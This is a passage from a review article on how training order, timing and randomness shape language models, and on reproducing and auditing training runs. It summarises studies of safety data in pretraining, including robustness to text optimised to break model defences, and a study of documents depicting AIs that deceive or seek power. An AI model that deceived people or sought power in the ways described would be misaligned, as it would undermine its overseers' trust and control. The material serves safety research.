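In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, varying when safety-related text entered the run. This text included harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger and conversations in which a harmful request is refused. In one version, they also scattered a special tag through harmful passages so that the model learned to predict the tag near such content.

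Training introduced the safety text either at the start, after 20% of the tokens, or after 60%. Before that point, the model saw only safe text. A control model saw only safe text for the whole run.

Under ordinary sampling, the models that started on safety text 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining gave the fewest harmful answers, both right after pretraining and after instruction tuning. The control model was the least safe right after pretraining. The differences were clearest after one epoch of fine-tuning on mathematics problems, when the model that started at 20% was the safest.

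The ranking changed when the researchers used the tag to filter answers as the model wrote them. Their program kept ten candidate answers and repeatedly dropped those most likely to lead to the tag. With this filter, the model that had seen safety text from the start was the safest at all three stages. But when the researchers added text optimised to break the model's defences, the models that first saw safety text 20% or 60% of the way through training were more robust.

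This experiment compares different starting times, but every model except the control saw safety text until the end. The safety phase lasted 600, 480 or 240 billion tokens, so an earlier start also meant more safety text. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that timing must matter too because more safety text did not consistently make the models safer. That could also happen if timing made no difference and an intermediate amount of safety text were best. Their error bars for ordinary sampling come from five samples of each model's answers, so they don't show how much the results would vary across repeated pretraining runs.

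A cleaner test would give each model the same safety documents in a window of the same length, placed early, midway or late in training, and fill the other windows with the same ordinary text.

### Stories about AI behaviour

Tice and colleagues tested whether text about AI systems affects how a language model behaves when it acts as an AI assistant. They generated documents, such as news articles and science fiction, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts as its developers would want. Other documents described an AI that deceives people or seeks power, which the researchers call misaligned behaviour.

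The main runs used 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion tokens of longer, higher-quality text in a stage called midtraining. Some models got the AI documents throughout, about 5.5 billion tokens in all. Others branched from the baseline run and got 500 million tokens of the documents, either during midtraining or in a short extra stage at the end. The extra stage mixed the documents with 500 million tokens of earlier data.

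The researchers then gave the models thousands of scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. On scenarios with matching documents, the baseline chose the misaligned option 45% of the time, and the model that got the aligned documents throughout chose it 9% of the time. On scenarios without matching documents, the figures were 40% and 6%. Removing most text about AI from the training data also reduced misaligned choices, to 31% on scenarios with matching documents and 22% on those without.

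Among the models tested before post-training, those given the documents late showed the largest effect, although they saw only an eleventh as much AI text as the model given it throughout. This is evidence against a special influence of early text on this behaviour, but it doesn't isolate timing, because the documents were also far more concentrated late in training. They made up half of the extra stage at the end and only about 1% of the main run.

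The effect persisted after post-training. After fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and then on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers, the model that got the aligned documents throughout chose the misaligned option in 13.2% of scenarios, compared with 15.2% for the model that got them only at the end. Spreading the documents over the whole run may make their effect slightly more durable, but a two-point gap between single runs is weak evidence, and the first model had seen eleven times as much of the aligned text.

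The misaligned documents had a less lasting effect. A model trained on them throughout made more misaligned choices than the baseline before post-training (51% against 45%), but fewer afterward. Tice and colleagues suggest that the documents may have made the unwanted behaviour easier for post-training to target. However, some models trained on the misaligned documents late remained more misaligned than the baseline after post-training.

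The scenarios measure which of two written options a model picks in a single reply, so the results don't show that pretraining fixes a model's goals or values. To show that a goal is fixed, researchers would need evidence that the model pursues it in many situations and keeps it despite later training meant to change it.

### Reasoning data before or after pretraining

Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) asked in *Front-Loading Reasoning* whether fine-tuning can make up for what a model missed in pretraining. They pretrained eight-billion-parameter models on one trillion tokens. For some models, 20% of those tokens were worked problems in mathematics, science and programming, while the baseline had none. They then fine-tuned the models on such problems and trained them further with reinforcement learning.

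The table compares the baseline with the model with the broadest mixture of reasoning data, after both were fine-tuned on the same high-quality set. The tests changed between stages, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Stage | Baseline | Reasoning data in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 52.7 | 64.1 |
| After fine-tuning | 29.9 | 51.0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 37.9 | 56.7 |

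Doubling the fine-tuning data raised the baseline's score to 34.0, still below the 37.3 of the weakest model that had seen reasoning data in pretraining. Akter and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning cannot fully replace early reasoning data.

The advantage clearly survived these later stages, but the experiment doesn't show that timing caused it. The models in the right-hand column saw 200 billion tokens of reasoning data in pretraining. To match that amount, the 4.8 million fine-tuning examples would have to average about 42,000 tokens each, but the limit was 32,000. The baseline therefore saw much less reasoning data in total. Fine-tuning also used a learning rate one-sixtieth of the pretraining peak, and the warm-start experiments showed that a low rate makes an earlier gap harder to close.

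Reasoning data were present throughout pretraining, so the comparison can't show whether the first hundred billion tokens had more influence than the last hundred billion.

The choice of fine-tuning data could also outweigh the benefit of including reasoning data in pretraining. Models pretrained with reasoning data averaged 31% to 32% in mathematics after fine-tuning on large sets of mixed quality, while the baseline scored 43% after fine-tuning on the smaller, high-quality set.

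### When longer pretraining makes fine-tuning harder

Pretraining may also make later learning harder. In 2021, Hernandez and colleagues used the word "ossification" for cases where pretraining leaves a model's weights less able to adapt to fine-tuning data. This resembles the harm from a warm start.

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that more pretraining can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, to follow instructions. The checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better before fine-tuning than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, but afterward it was about 3% worse at following instructions and 2% worse on a science test.

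The cause seems to be forgetting more than difficulty learning the new task. In checkpoints fine-tuned to answer questions about images, longer pretraining kept improving the score on that task. But the models with longer pretraining also forgot more of what they had known, and on one test of everyday physical reasoning this loss outweighed the benefit of the extra pretraining.

The OLMo-1B checkpoints come from a single run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones had also trained at lower rates. To avoid this, Springer and colleagues pretrained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. They added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had been pretrained, the more the noise damaged its predictions of ordinary text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also did more damage after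 longer pretraining.

As pretraining gets longer, each doubling of the data lowers the loss by less, while the damage from later fine-tuning keeps growing. Suppose three successive doublings lower the loss before fine-tuning by 0.10, 0.05 and 0.025, and each adds 0.04 to the damage. The loss after fine-tuning then falls by 0.06 with the first doubling and 0.01 with the second, but rises by 0.015 with the third. A lower learning rate in fine-tuning reduces the damage, but it can stop the model from learning the new task properly.

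This harm did not appear in models with seven billion parameters pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. The larger models may not have reached the point where it begins, since they were trained on about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for OLMo-1B.

The 3-trillion-token checkpoint differs from the 2.3-trillion-token one only in its last 700 billion tokens, so the additional late training did the harm. The finding is therefore not evidence that early examples have more influence than late ones. It is consistent with the branching experiments, which found that longer pretraining can make fine-tuning less stable under small perturbations.

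### How the loss landscape changes during pretraining

*How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why a run's sensitivity changes. The researchers measured sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss in any direction, throughout the pretraining of language models, mainly with 93 and 170 million parameters. Sharpness was very high just after the first update, then fell steeply early in training.

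High curvature makes nearby runs separate if the learning rate is too large. As in the section on gradient steps, each step multiplies a small gap by $1-\eta h$, where $h$ is the curvature. At a learning rate of 0.001, a curvature of 3,000 gives a factor of −2, so the gap doubles and changes sign at every step. A curvature of 500 gives a factor of 0.5, and the gap halves. Two runs can therefore separate even in a valley, if it is steep enough. In general, small gaps shrink only while

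$$\eta<\frac{2}{h}$$

Training normally starts with a learning-rate warm-up. When Zhou and colleagues shortened the warm-up to 16 steps, the loss spiked or stopped falling for a while. Within a certain range, higher peak learning rates needed a longer warm-up.

The decline in sharpness could also explain why Kwok and colleagues' image networks became less sensitive to perturbations during warm-up. This explanation is tentative because earlier studies of small networks often found that sharpness rose during training.

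Gradient noise matters more later in pretraining. Large batches, which have less noise, led the models to deeper, narrower basins than small batches did. This may reconcile the early flattening with the growing fragility that Springer and colleagues found, because their runs lowered the learning rate to zero, which reduces noise much as larger batches do.

Zhou and colleagues' theory gives the probability of finding a run in basin $i$ as

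$$P(i)\propto\frac{e^{-L_i/\tau}}{\sqrt{\det H_i}}$$

where $L_i$ is the lowest loss in the basin, $H_i$ is the Hessian at that point, and $\tau$ measures the noise, which is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. For a model with one parameter and two basins of equal depth, with curvatures 1 and 4, the run is in the wider basin two thirds of the time. The starting point and the early data don't appear in the formula. But it describes a run that has had time to move between basins many times, and a real run may never leave the first basin it settles in if the barriers are high and the noise is low.

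In one experiment, the timing of an increase in batch size had little lasting effect on the loss. All the runs began with small batches and switched at different points to batches two or four times as large. The loss curves of runs with the same final batch size eventually merged. The experiment did not test data order, and models with the same loss can still follow different rules.

### Forgetting and traces of training order

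Training on later data can overwrite what a model learned from earlier data, which reduces lock-in. Examples include the forgetting that Springer and colleagues measured and the large effect of AI documents at the end of pretraining. How much a model forgets depends on how far later training moves its weights and on whether what it learned before still helps it predict the later data.

A model can retain information about the order in which it learned things. Krasheninnikov and colleagues report in *Fresh in memory* (2025) that language models' activations linearly encode how recently a piece of information appeared in training, so a weighted sum of the activations indicates whether it came earlier or later. This might help investigators trace a model's origin.

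A model's final parameters can reveal the order of its training data even when the early data has no lasting influence. In the one-parameter example from the section on gradient steps, the run ends at about 0.526 if batch B comes last and at about 0.474 if batch A does. Anyone who knows these two values can tell the order from the final parameter, however long the run was. The parameter shows which batch came last, but the starting point no longer affects it.

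Researchers could test whether a trace of early training affects behaviour by swapping the early and late positions of two sets of documents across several seeds, then comparing the models' answers to questions that neither set covers. If the trace changed but the answers did not, the order would have left a record without affecting behaviour. If the answers changed too, further training on both sets together would show whether the difference lasts.

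## Reproducing and auditing a training run

A team that repeats a training run can aim for identical parameters, equivalent behaviour, or the same distribution of outcomes over many seeds. Identical parameters are the strictest standard and the easiest to check, because the team only has to compare two files bit for bit.

Two models can behave equivalently even if their parameters differ. The toy solutions $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, for example, give the same output for every input. For a large model, a claim of equivalence depends on a set of test questions and a tolerance. If two models give the same answers to 3,000 questions drawn at random from some source, we can say with 95% confidence that they disagree on less than about 0.1% of the questions in that source. They may still disagree often on other kinds of question, as the 100 fine-tuned BERT models did.

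Reproducing a training procedure, rather than a single run, means getting the same distribution of outcomes. Suppose 70% of the original team's runs learn one rule and 30% learn another. A faithful reproduction gives the same proportions across many runs, even if its first run learns the rarer rule. A team that repeats one run exactly 29 times gets the same outcome each time and doesn't learn how other seeds would turn out.

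### Why a fixed seed may not be enough

Computers store a model's parameters with a limited number of digits, so nearly every calculation rounds its result. As a result, the order in which numbers are added can change the total. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of $(10^8+10^{-6})-10^8$, which comes out as 0 in single precision because the small number is lost to rounding when it is added to the large one. Doing the subtraction first gives the correct answer, $10^{-6}$.

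Graphics processors (GPUs), which do most AI training, split a long sum among many units that work at the same time. Fast programs add the partial sums in whatever order the units finish, and that order varies from run to run. Qiang and colleagues repeated the same gradient calculation ten times. The largest deviation in any gradient value averaged 0.00024 for one type of attention and 0.00049 for another, but it was zero when the order of addition was fixed.

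A fixed order on one machine still doesn't guarantee the same result on another. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, distinguish determinism, where a calculation gives the same result every time on the same machine, from reproducibility, where it gives the same bits on different hardware. They list several reasons why a deterministic run may fail to be reproducible:

- Different chips divide up and add long sums in different orders.
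- Some chips compute $a\times b+c$ in one operation and round once, while others multiply, round, add and round again. With two-digit arithmetic, $1.1\times1.1-1.2$ gives 0.01 with one rounding and 0 with two.
- Some chips replace numbers very close to zero with zero, and others keep them.
- The same seed produces different random numbers on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU, because each has its own generator.

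The number of GPUs can also affect a run. Many data-loading programs divide the examples among the GPUs, so a run on 16 GPUs may process them in a different order from a run on eight, even with the same seed.

Software versions are another source of variation. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) cites an earlier study that found accuracy varied on identical hardware when only NVIDIA's software versions changed. The paper also notes that the documentation for cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural network operations, does not guarantee bitwise reproducibility across chip designs.

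### One changed bit

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured how much tiny differences between training runs matter. They trained a 14-layer image network on CIFAR-10 for 500 epochs and varied one source of randomness at a time, with 100 runs for each. The sources were the starting weights, the order of the data, the random alterations to images, and the uncontrolled order of operations in cuDNN.

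All the sources had nearly the same effect. The standard deviation of test accuracy was between 0.22 and 0.25 percentage points for each source, and pairs of networks disagreed on 10.5% to 10.7% of test images. If their errors had been independent, they would have disagreed on about 19%.

They then made all these sources deterministic and changed one randomly chosen weight in the first layer by the smallest amount the computer could represent, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. Over 100 runs, this produced a standard deviation of 0.21 points in accuracy and disagreement on 10.6% of images, almost as much as varying all the sources at once. In one pair of runs, the gap in accuracy was 0.18 points after the first epoch, 2.33 after the second and 10.42 after the third, but only about 0.1 at the end of training.

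The effect also appeared in a small language model and in a larger image network trained on ImageNet. It was weaker on handwritten digits, where networks disagreed on 0.30% of images after a one-bit change and on 0.56% when all sources varied. A one-bit change altered none of the predictions of linear models, but adding a single hidden layer made training unstable.

Repeating the early steps of a run exactly can fix its basin without fixing its individual predictions. Summers and Dinneen kept everything deterministic for the first 50 epochs, a tenth of the run, and only then let the randomness vary. The final accuracies varied nearly as much as when the randomness varied from the start. This seems to conflict with the branching experiments, which found that a run's basin is usually settled by then, but both results can hold because networks in the same basin can still make different predictions.

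Teams can make behaviour more consistent without matching any parameters. Averaging the predictions of 20 separately trained networks reduced disagreement from 10.7% between single networks to 2.0% between averages, but took 20 times the training compute. Averaging five checkpoints from one run whose learning rate repeatedly fell to zero and rose again reduced disagreement to 6.1% with no extra training compute.

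### What deterministic training costs

Summers and Dinneen reported that making cuDNN deterministic slowed their small image network by about 15%. They also noted that cuDNN's randomness has no seed, so a researcher can switch it off but can't replay it.

In current language models, the main slowdown from deterministic training comes in the backward pass of attention, which computes gradients. Qiang and colleagues report that the deterministic mode of FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention program, processes up to 37.9% less data per second in this pass. *FoldAttention* (2026) reports a reduction of up to 25% for its successor, FlashAttention-4. Making most other parts of a transformer deterministic slows large training runs only slightly, because each sum stays within one block of the chip or the program can avoid splitting it.

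Much of the slowdown in deterministic attention comes from processing units waiting their turn to add their results. Qiang and colleagues rearranged the work so that units finish in a sequence that fits the fixed order of addition, which made the deterministic pass up to 28% faster. A whole transformer block became only about 5% faster on average, because this pass is a small part of the work. For the same reason, determinism slows a complete training run by less than 37.9%.

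Reproducing a reinforcement learning run also requires deterministic text generation, because the model trains on answers it generates during the run. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a method that gave identical outputs in 1,000 repeated runs of an eight-billion-parameter model but reduced throughput by about 61.5%. Another team reduced the throughput loss to about 34% and extended the method to fully reproducible reinforcement learning. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* concludes that exact reproduction of large models is an engineering problem and not a fundamental limit.

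Exact reproduction across different hardware is far more demanding. Gensyn, where Donaghy and colleagues work, trained OPEN-1B, a 1.61-billion-parameter language model, on 400 billion tokens. Every training step gives bit-for-bit identical results on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple GPUs and CPUs. Gensyn's software fixes the order of additions in every sum and always rounds the same way. It also computes each random number from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the number doesn't depend on the chip.

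Donaghy and colleagues estimate that reproducible training takes about five times as long as optimised ordinary training. On six machines, an ordinary version of the model processed 5.2 times as many tokens per second as the reproducible one. This understates the slowdown, because the reproducible version used faster 8-bit arithmetic while the ordinary one used 16-bit. With 16-bit arithmetic in both, the ratio was 8.8. The 5.2 figure also excludes the fingerprint of the model's state that the released run computed at every step. Including it raises that ratio to 6.7.

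Many teams can afford to reproduce a training run exactly on one kind of machine, but reproducing it across different hardware would multiply the cost of an already expensive run. Neither kind of reproduction makes training less path dependent. A deterministic program follows the same path each time it is rerun, but a different seed or a single changed example can still lead to a different solution.

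### How many runs reveal a rare rule

Suppose 10% of runs under some procedure learn a different rule from the rest. The chance that $n$ independent runs all miss it is $0.9^n$. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once,

$$1-0.9^n\ge0.95\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln0.05}{\ln0.9}\approx28.4$$

so the team needs 29 runs. Three runs would reveal the rule 27% of the time and five runs 41% of the time. If only 1% of runs learn it, the team needs 299.

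Sevetlidis and Pavlidis suggest at least five seeds for small and medium experiments and at least three for ones that need more compute. That can be enough to estimate a large average effect, but a rule that one run in ten learns will usually not appear in any of five runs.

If 29 runs all learn the same rule, a team can be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% of runs would learn a different one. Measuring how often runs learn a different rule takes many more runs than detecting one that does. A team needs about 385 runs to estimate a true rate of 10% to within three percentage points.

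These figures assume that the runs are independent in every respect the claim covers. If all 29 runs share one data order, developers can use them to measure the effect of the starting weights but not the effect of the order. If the runs are fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model, they provide no evidence about variation in pretraining. The compute needed for separate pretraining runs limits what developers can learn about large models. For models of the size that Tice and colleagues trained, 29 pretraining runs would take about 580,000 H100 hours.

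### What an audit of one model can establish

An auditor who tests a released model learns how those particular parameters behave on the tests. The findings apply to every exact copy, apart from small differences in output that hardware can cause. Someone deciding whether to use that model may not need to know how models trained from other seeds behave.

An auditor who tests only the released model can't tell how often the training procedure produces models that pass. Suppose each run has a 10% chance of producing a model that passes a safety test. A developer who trains 20 models has an 88% chance of getting at least one that passes, and can release that one. The auditor will correctly find that the released model passes, but a model retrained from scratch with a new seed will have a 90% chance of failing. To judge the procedure, the auditor therefore has to know how many runs the developer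 made and how it chose among them.

Tests of the finished model alone cannot show which data or which stage of training produced a behaviour. A model that relies on a shortcut may have learned it from its earliest examples, from its last ones, or by chance from its starting weights. To tell these explanations apart, an auditor needs records of the run and ideally the means to repeat parts of it.

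### What to record during training

An auditor cannot detect order effects from a list of training documents alone, because two runs with the same list can take different training paths, as LeDoux's addition experiment showed. Even ten documents can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways.

Sevetlidis and Pavlidis propose a fuller record. Its main items answer different questions:

| Item | Question it answers |
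|---|---|
| Sequence of example identifiers, with an order hash for each epoch | Did two runs see the same examples in the same order? |
| Saved weights, optimiser averages, normalisation statistics and any stored examples | What did the run carry forward from earlier steps? |
| Separate random-number settings for starting weights, data order and image alterations | Which random choices differed between two runs? |
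| Code, settings, software versions and hardware | Could a change of equipment or software explain the difference? |
| A note of what the program kept or reset between training phases | Did history from pretraining affect the first steps of fine-tuning? |
| Paired runs that change one source of history | How much did that source affect the final model? |

An order hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from the full sequence of training examples. If two examples change places, the hash almost certainly changes. Two teams can therefore check whether they used the same order by comparing a few characters. Nobody can recover the order from the hash, so the developer must also keep the sequence or a program that regenerates it.

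OPEN-1B shows that this record can be small. Donaghy and colleagues made the entire data order depend only on the seed and a list of the files, regardless of the number of GPUs. To resume at any step, their program needs only the number of documents used from each source, the number of passes through each source, the state of one random-number generator, and any text left over from the last document.

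Data order also matters for security, because an attacker who can influence it may be able to affect the model without changing the data.

When the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, Annex XI, which lists the technical documentation for general-purpose models, did not explicitly require data order, random seeds or checkpoints.

### Changing one source at a time

The logs record what happened during a run, but only an experiment can show whether a given part of the run affected the result. To test the effect of batch order with their two-branch design, Sevetlidis and Pavlidis suggest recording the batches in a window after the branch, typically one epoch. One copy of the model trains on these batches in the recorded order and the other in a new order. Each example gets the same random alterations in both copies.

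A test of the optimiser's history instead keeps the running averages in one copy and resets them to zero in the other, while both train on the same batches in the same order. The window should last one to two half-lives of the average, or about 70 to 140 steps for momentum with $\beta=0.99$.

The estimated effect is the average difference within pairs:

$$\bar\delta=\frac1S\sum_{j=1}^{S}\Big[M\big(f_j^{\text{changed}}\big)-M\big(f_j^{\text{control}}\big)\Big]$$

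Here $S$ is the number of seeds, $f_j$ is the final model from seed $j$, and $M$ is a measure such as accuracy on a fixed test.

A small average difference doesn't by itself show that the change was harmless, because an experiment with few runs may be too imprecise to find an effect. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis therefore recommend choosing in advance the largest negligible difference, $\varepsilon$. The team can claim equivalence if the 90% confidence interval for $\bar\delta$ lies entirely between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$.

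Suppose five pairs differ in accuracy by 0.1, −0.2, 0.3, 0.0 and 0.1 percentage points. The mean is 0.06, and the 90% interval is about −0.11 to 0.23. The result supports equivalence if the team had chosen a margin of 0.5 points, but not if it had chosen 0.2. It supports equivalence only in average accuracy, and two groups can have the same average even if one contains more runs that follow an unusual rule.

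The design is weaker when training is very sensitive to small changes. After the window, Sevetlidis and Pavlidis let the two copies see their data in different orders, so the copies may diverge even if the original change had no special effect. Running additional pairs with no change during the window would measure this background difference. Giving both copies identical batches to the end would remove the noise from data order, but a trivial change could still make them diverge, as the single-bit experiment shows.

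### Checking a training claim from replayed segments

An auditor can also use checkpoints to test whether a developer trained a model as it claims. In *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), the developer keeps a log of checkpoints and of the examples in each batch. A verifier picks some of the logged steps, repeats the training from the checkpoint before each, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Jia and colleagues intended the method for settling who owns a model and for checking the work of outside computers that train part of one.

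Replaying a run in short segments avoids much of the problem of sensitivity to rounding differences. These differences can lead to a different model over a whole run, but a faithful replay of a short segment usually ends close to the reported checkpoint, and the next segment starts again from the developer's saved parameters.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, extended this approach to claims about what a model trained on. The developer hands over the data in order, the training settings and the checkpoints. If a segment runs from checkpoint $W_{i-1}$ to $W_i$ and the verifier's replay ends at $\hat W_i$, the error is

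$$\frac{\lVert\hat W_i-W_i\rVert}{\tfrac12\big(\lVert\hat W_i-W_{i-1}\rVert+\lVert W_i-W_{i-1}\rVert\big)}$$

The verifier accepts the segment if the error is below a threshold. If both routes move the parameters by a distance of 10 and end 0.1 apart, the error is 0.01. A low threshold rejects some honestly reported segments because of hardware noise, while a high one leaves more room for undeclared changes.

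Replaying everything would take as much compute as the original training, so a verifier normally replays only a sample of segments. If 10% of segments are false, and replaying a false segment always exposes it, 29 random replays have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one segment in 1,000 is false, the chance is 2.9%.

Choi and colleagues add a cheaper test that can cover every segment. It relies on a model's tendency to fit recent training examples unusually well for a while. For an example $d$ and a set of unseen examples $D_v$, they measure this as

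$$\mathcal M(d,W)=\mathbb E_{d'\in D_v}\big[L(d',W)\big]-L(d,W)$$

The score is the average loss on unseen text minus the loss on a training passage, so losses of 3.0 and 2.8 give a score of 0.2. In experiments with GPT-2 and with Pythia, a family of open language models, the average score was highest at the checkpoint just after the segment that contained the examples, then gradually declined. A claimed segment is suspicious if the score doesn't rise after it. The full set of checks can take as little as 1.3% of the original computation.

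Even if replaying a training run reproduces its final parameters, a different, false history could end in the same parameters. Choi and colleagues therefore require the developer to fix the seed and the data order in advance, which makes such a history harder to construct afterwards. This also stops the developer from choosing a favourable seed after seeing the results, but only if the verifier knows about every run the developer committed to.

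Choi and colleagues say that their method is not provably robust and that an efficient check will almost certainly miss changes to a few data points. Later researchers found weaknesses in the original proof-of-learning scheme. The verifier also needs access to confidential data and parameters, which the developer has to trust it to keep secure.

Exact replay removes the need for a threshold. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) had the trainer calculate at higher precision than necessary, round the results, and record rounding decisions in doubtful cases for the auditor to copy. They reproduced training exactly on different types of NVIDIA GPU. The trainer must cooperate during the run, because nobody can recover the rounding decisions later.

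OPEN-1B goes further by allowing exact replay on hardware from different makers. Its developers released the training data, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash of the model's state at each of the 80,957 steps, so that many people can each check a few steps. Finding a single false step with 95% probability would require replaying about 76,900 different steps. If volunteers chose steps at random, some would repeat each other's work, and the total would rise to about 242,500 replays. A shared list of completed checks would prevent this repetition and cut the number of replays by about two-thirds.

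Donaghy and colleagues claim that such an audit lets someone be certain which biases may be present in the model. Exact replay can establish which data and calculations produced the parameters, but an auditor still has to test the model's behaviour to find out which rule it learned, since training on identical data with different seeds can lead to different rules.

### Testing a model's origin from its data order

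Data order can also help identify where a model came from. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi and colleagues (2025) use language models' tendency to memorize text from late in training better than text from early on. To test whether a suspect model descends from a known one, they measure the probabilities the suspect model assigns to passages from the known model's training data, and compare them with the order in which those passages appeared in training.

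If a developer shuffled the training data randomly, an independently trained model should not systematically assign higher probability to passages that came late in that developer's run. With 10,000 passages, chance correlations between probability and position in the training order have a standard deviation of about 0.01, so a correlation of 0.05 would be strong evidence of common origin. Kuditipudi and colleagues found such correlations in fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, which shows that they can survive further training.

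The test requires a reliable record of the order of the training data, and it works best when that order was random. If a developer trained on older documents first and newer ones last, an unrelated model might also favour the later passages, for example because it trained on more recent text. The test relies on the stronger trace that late data leave, so it doesn't show that early data shaped the model's behaviour.

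### When a mid-training evaluation holds for the final model

A check halfway through training is useful if it can reveal a problem before the developer has paid for the rest of the run. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* gives another reason to check then, which is that some properties, such as a model's goals, may be easier to examine while the model is still simple. This only helps if the result remains valid as the model becomes more capable.

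How well an early check predicts the final result depends on the property being measured. An image network's loss basin is determined early in training, while final accuracy in PolyPythias became predictable only late in the run. In the question-formation task, a check made while every run still followed the linear rule would have missed the later changes.

A mid-training result is a more reliable guide to the final model when the remaining training resembles what came before and the property has already been stable for some time. For example, Juneja and colleagues' fine-tuned models stayed in a cluster once they were near its centre. The result is less reliable when a new phase will change the data or the objective. Tice and colleagues' model that saw documents about misaligned AI throughout pretraining was worse than the baseline before post-training but better afterwards.

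A passing result after a mid-training correction needs particularly careful interpretation. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* suggests that training against a fault midway might create only a "shallow patch" that later training erases, though the post reports no experiment testing this.

Developers can measure how well a check predicts the outcome of training by applying it midway through many runs and comparing the results with the finished models. They also need to compare its accuracy with that of a simple guess. If 90% of runs end well, a check that passes every model is right 90% of the time but gives no useful warning. Even a perfect record leaves considerable doubt when the sample is small. If 20 out of 20 runs keep the property they had at the midpoint, the true share of runs that lose it could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

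Sevetlidis and Pavlidis say researchers should test an early indicator under different training methods and report its failures. The image experiments with early blur suggest that an indicator that works with one learning rate schedule may fail with another.

For a single expensive run, a developer can branch from the midpoint checkpoint instead of starting again. If 29 copies continue with different data orders and all keep the property, the chance that ordinary training noise will remove it is probably below 10%. This takes 29 times the computation needed to train one copy from the checkpoint to the end, and the estimate holds only for that checkpoint and that way of finishing the run.
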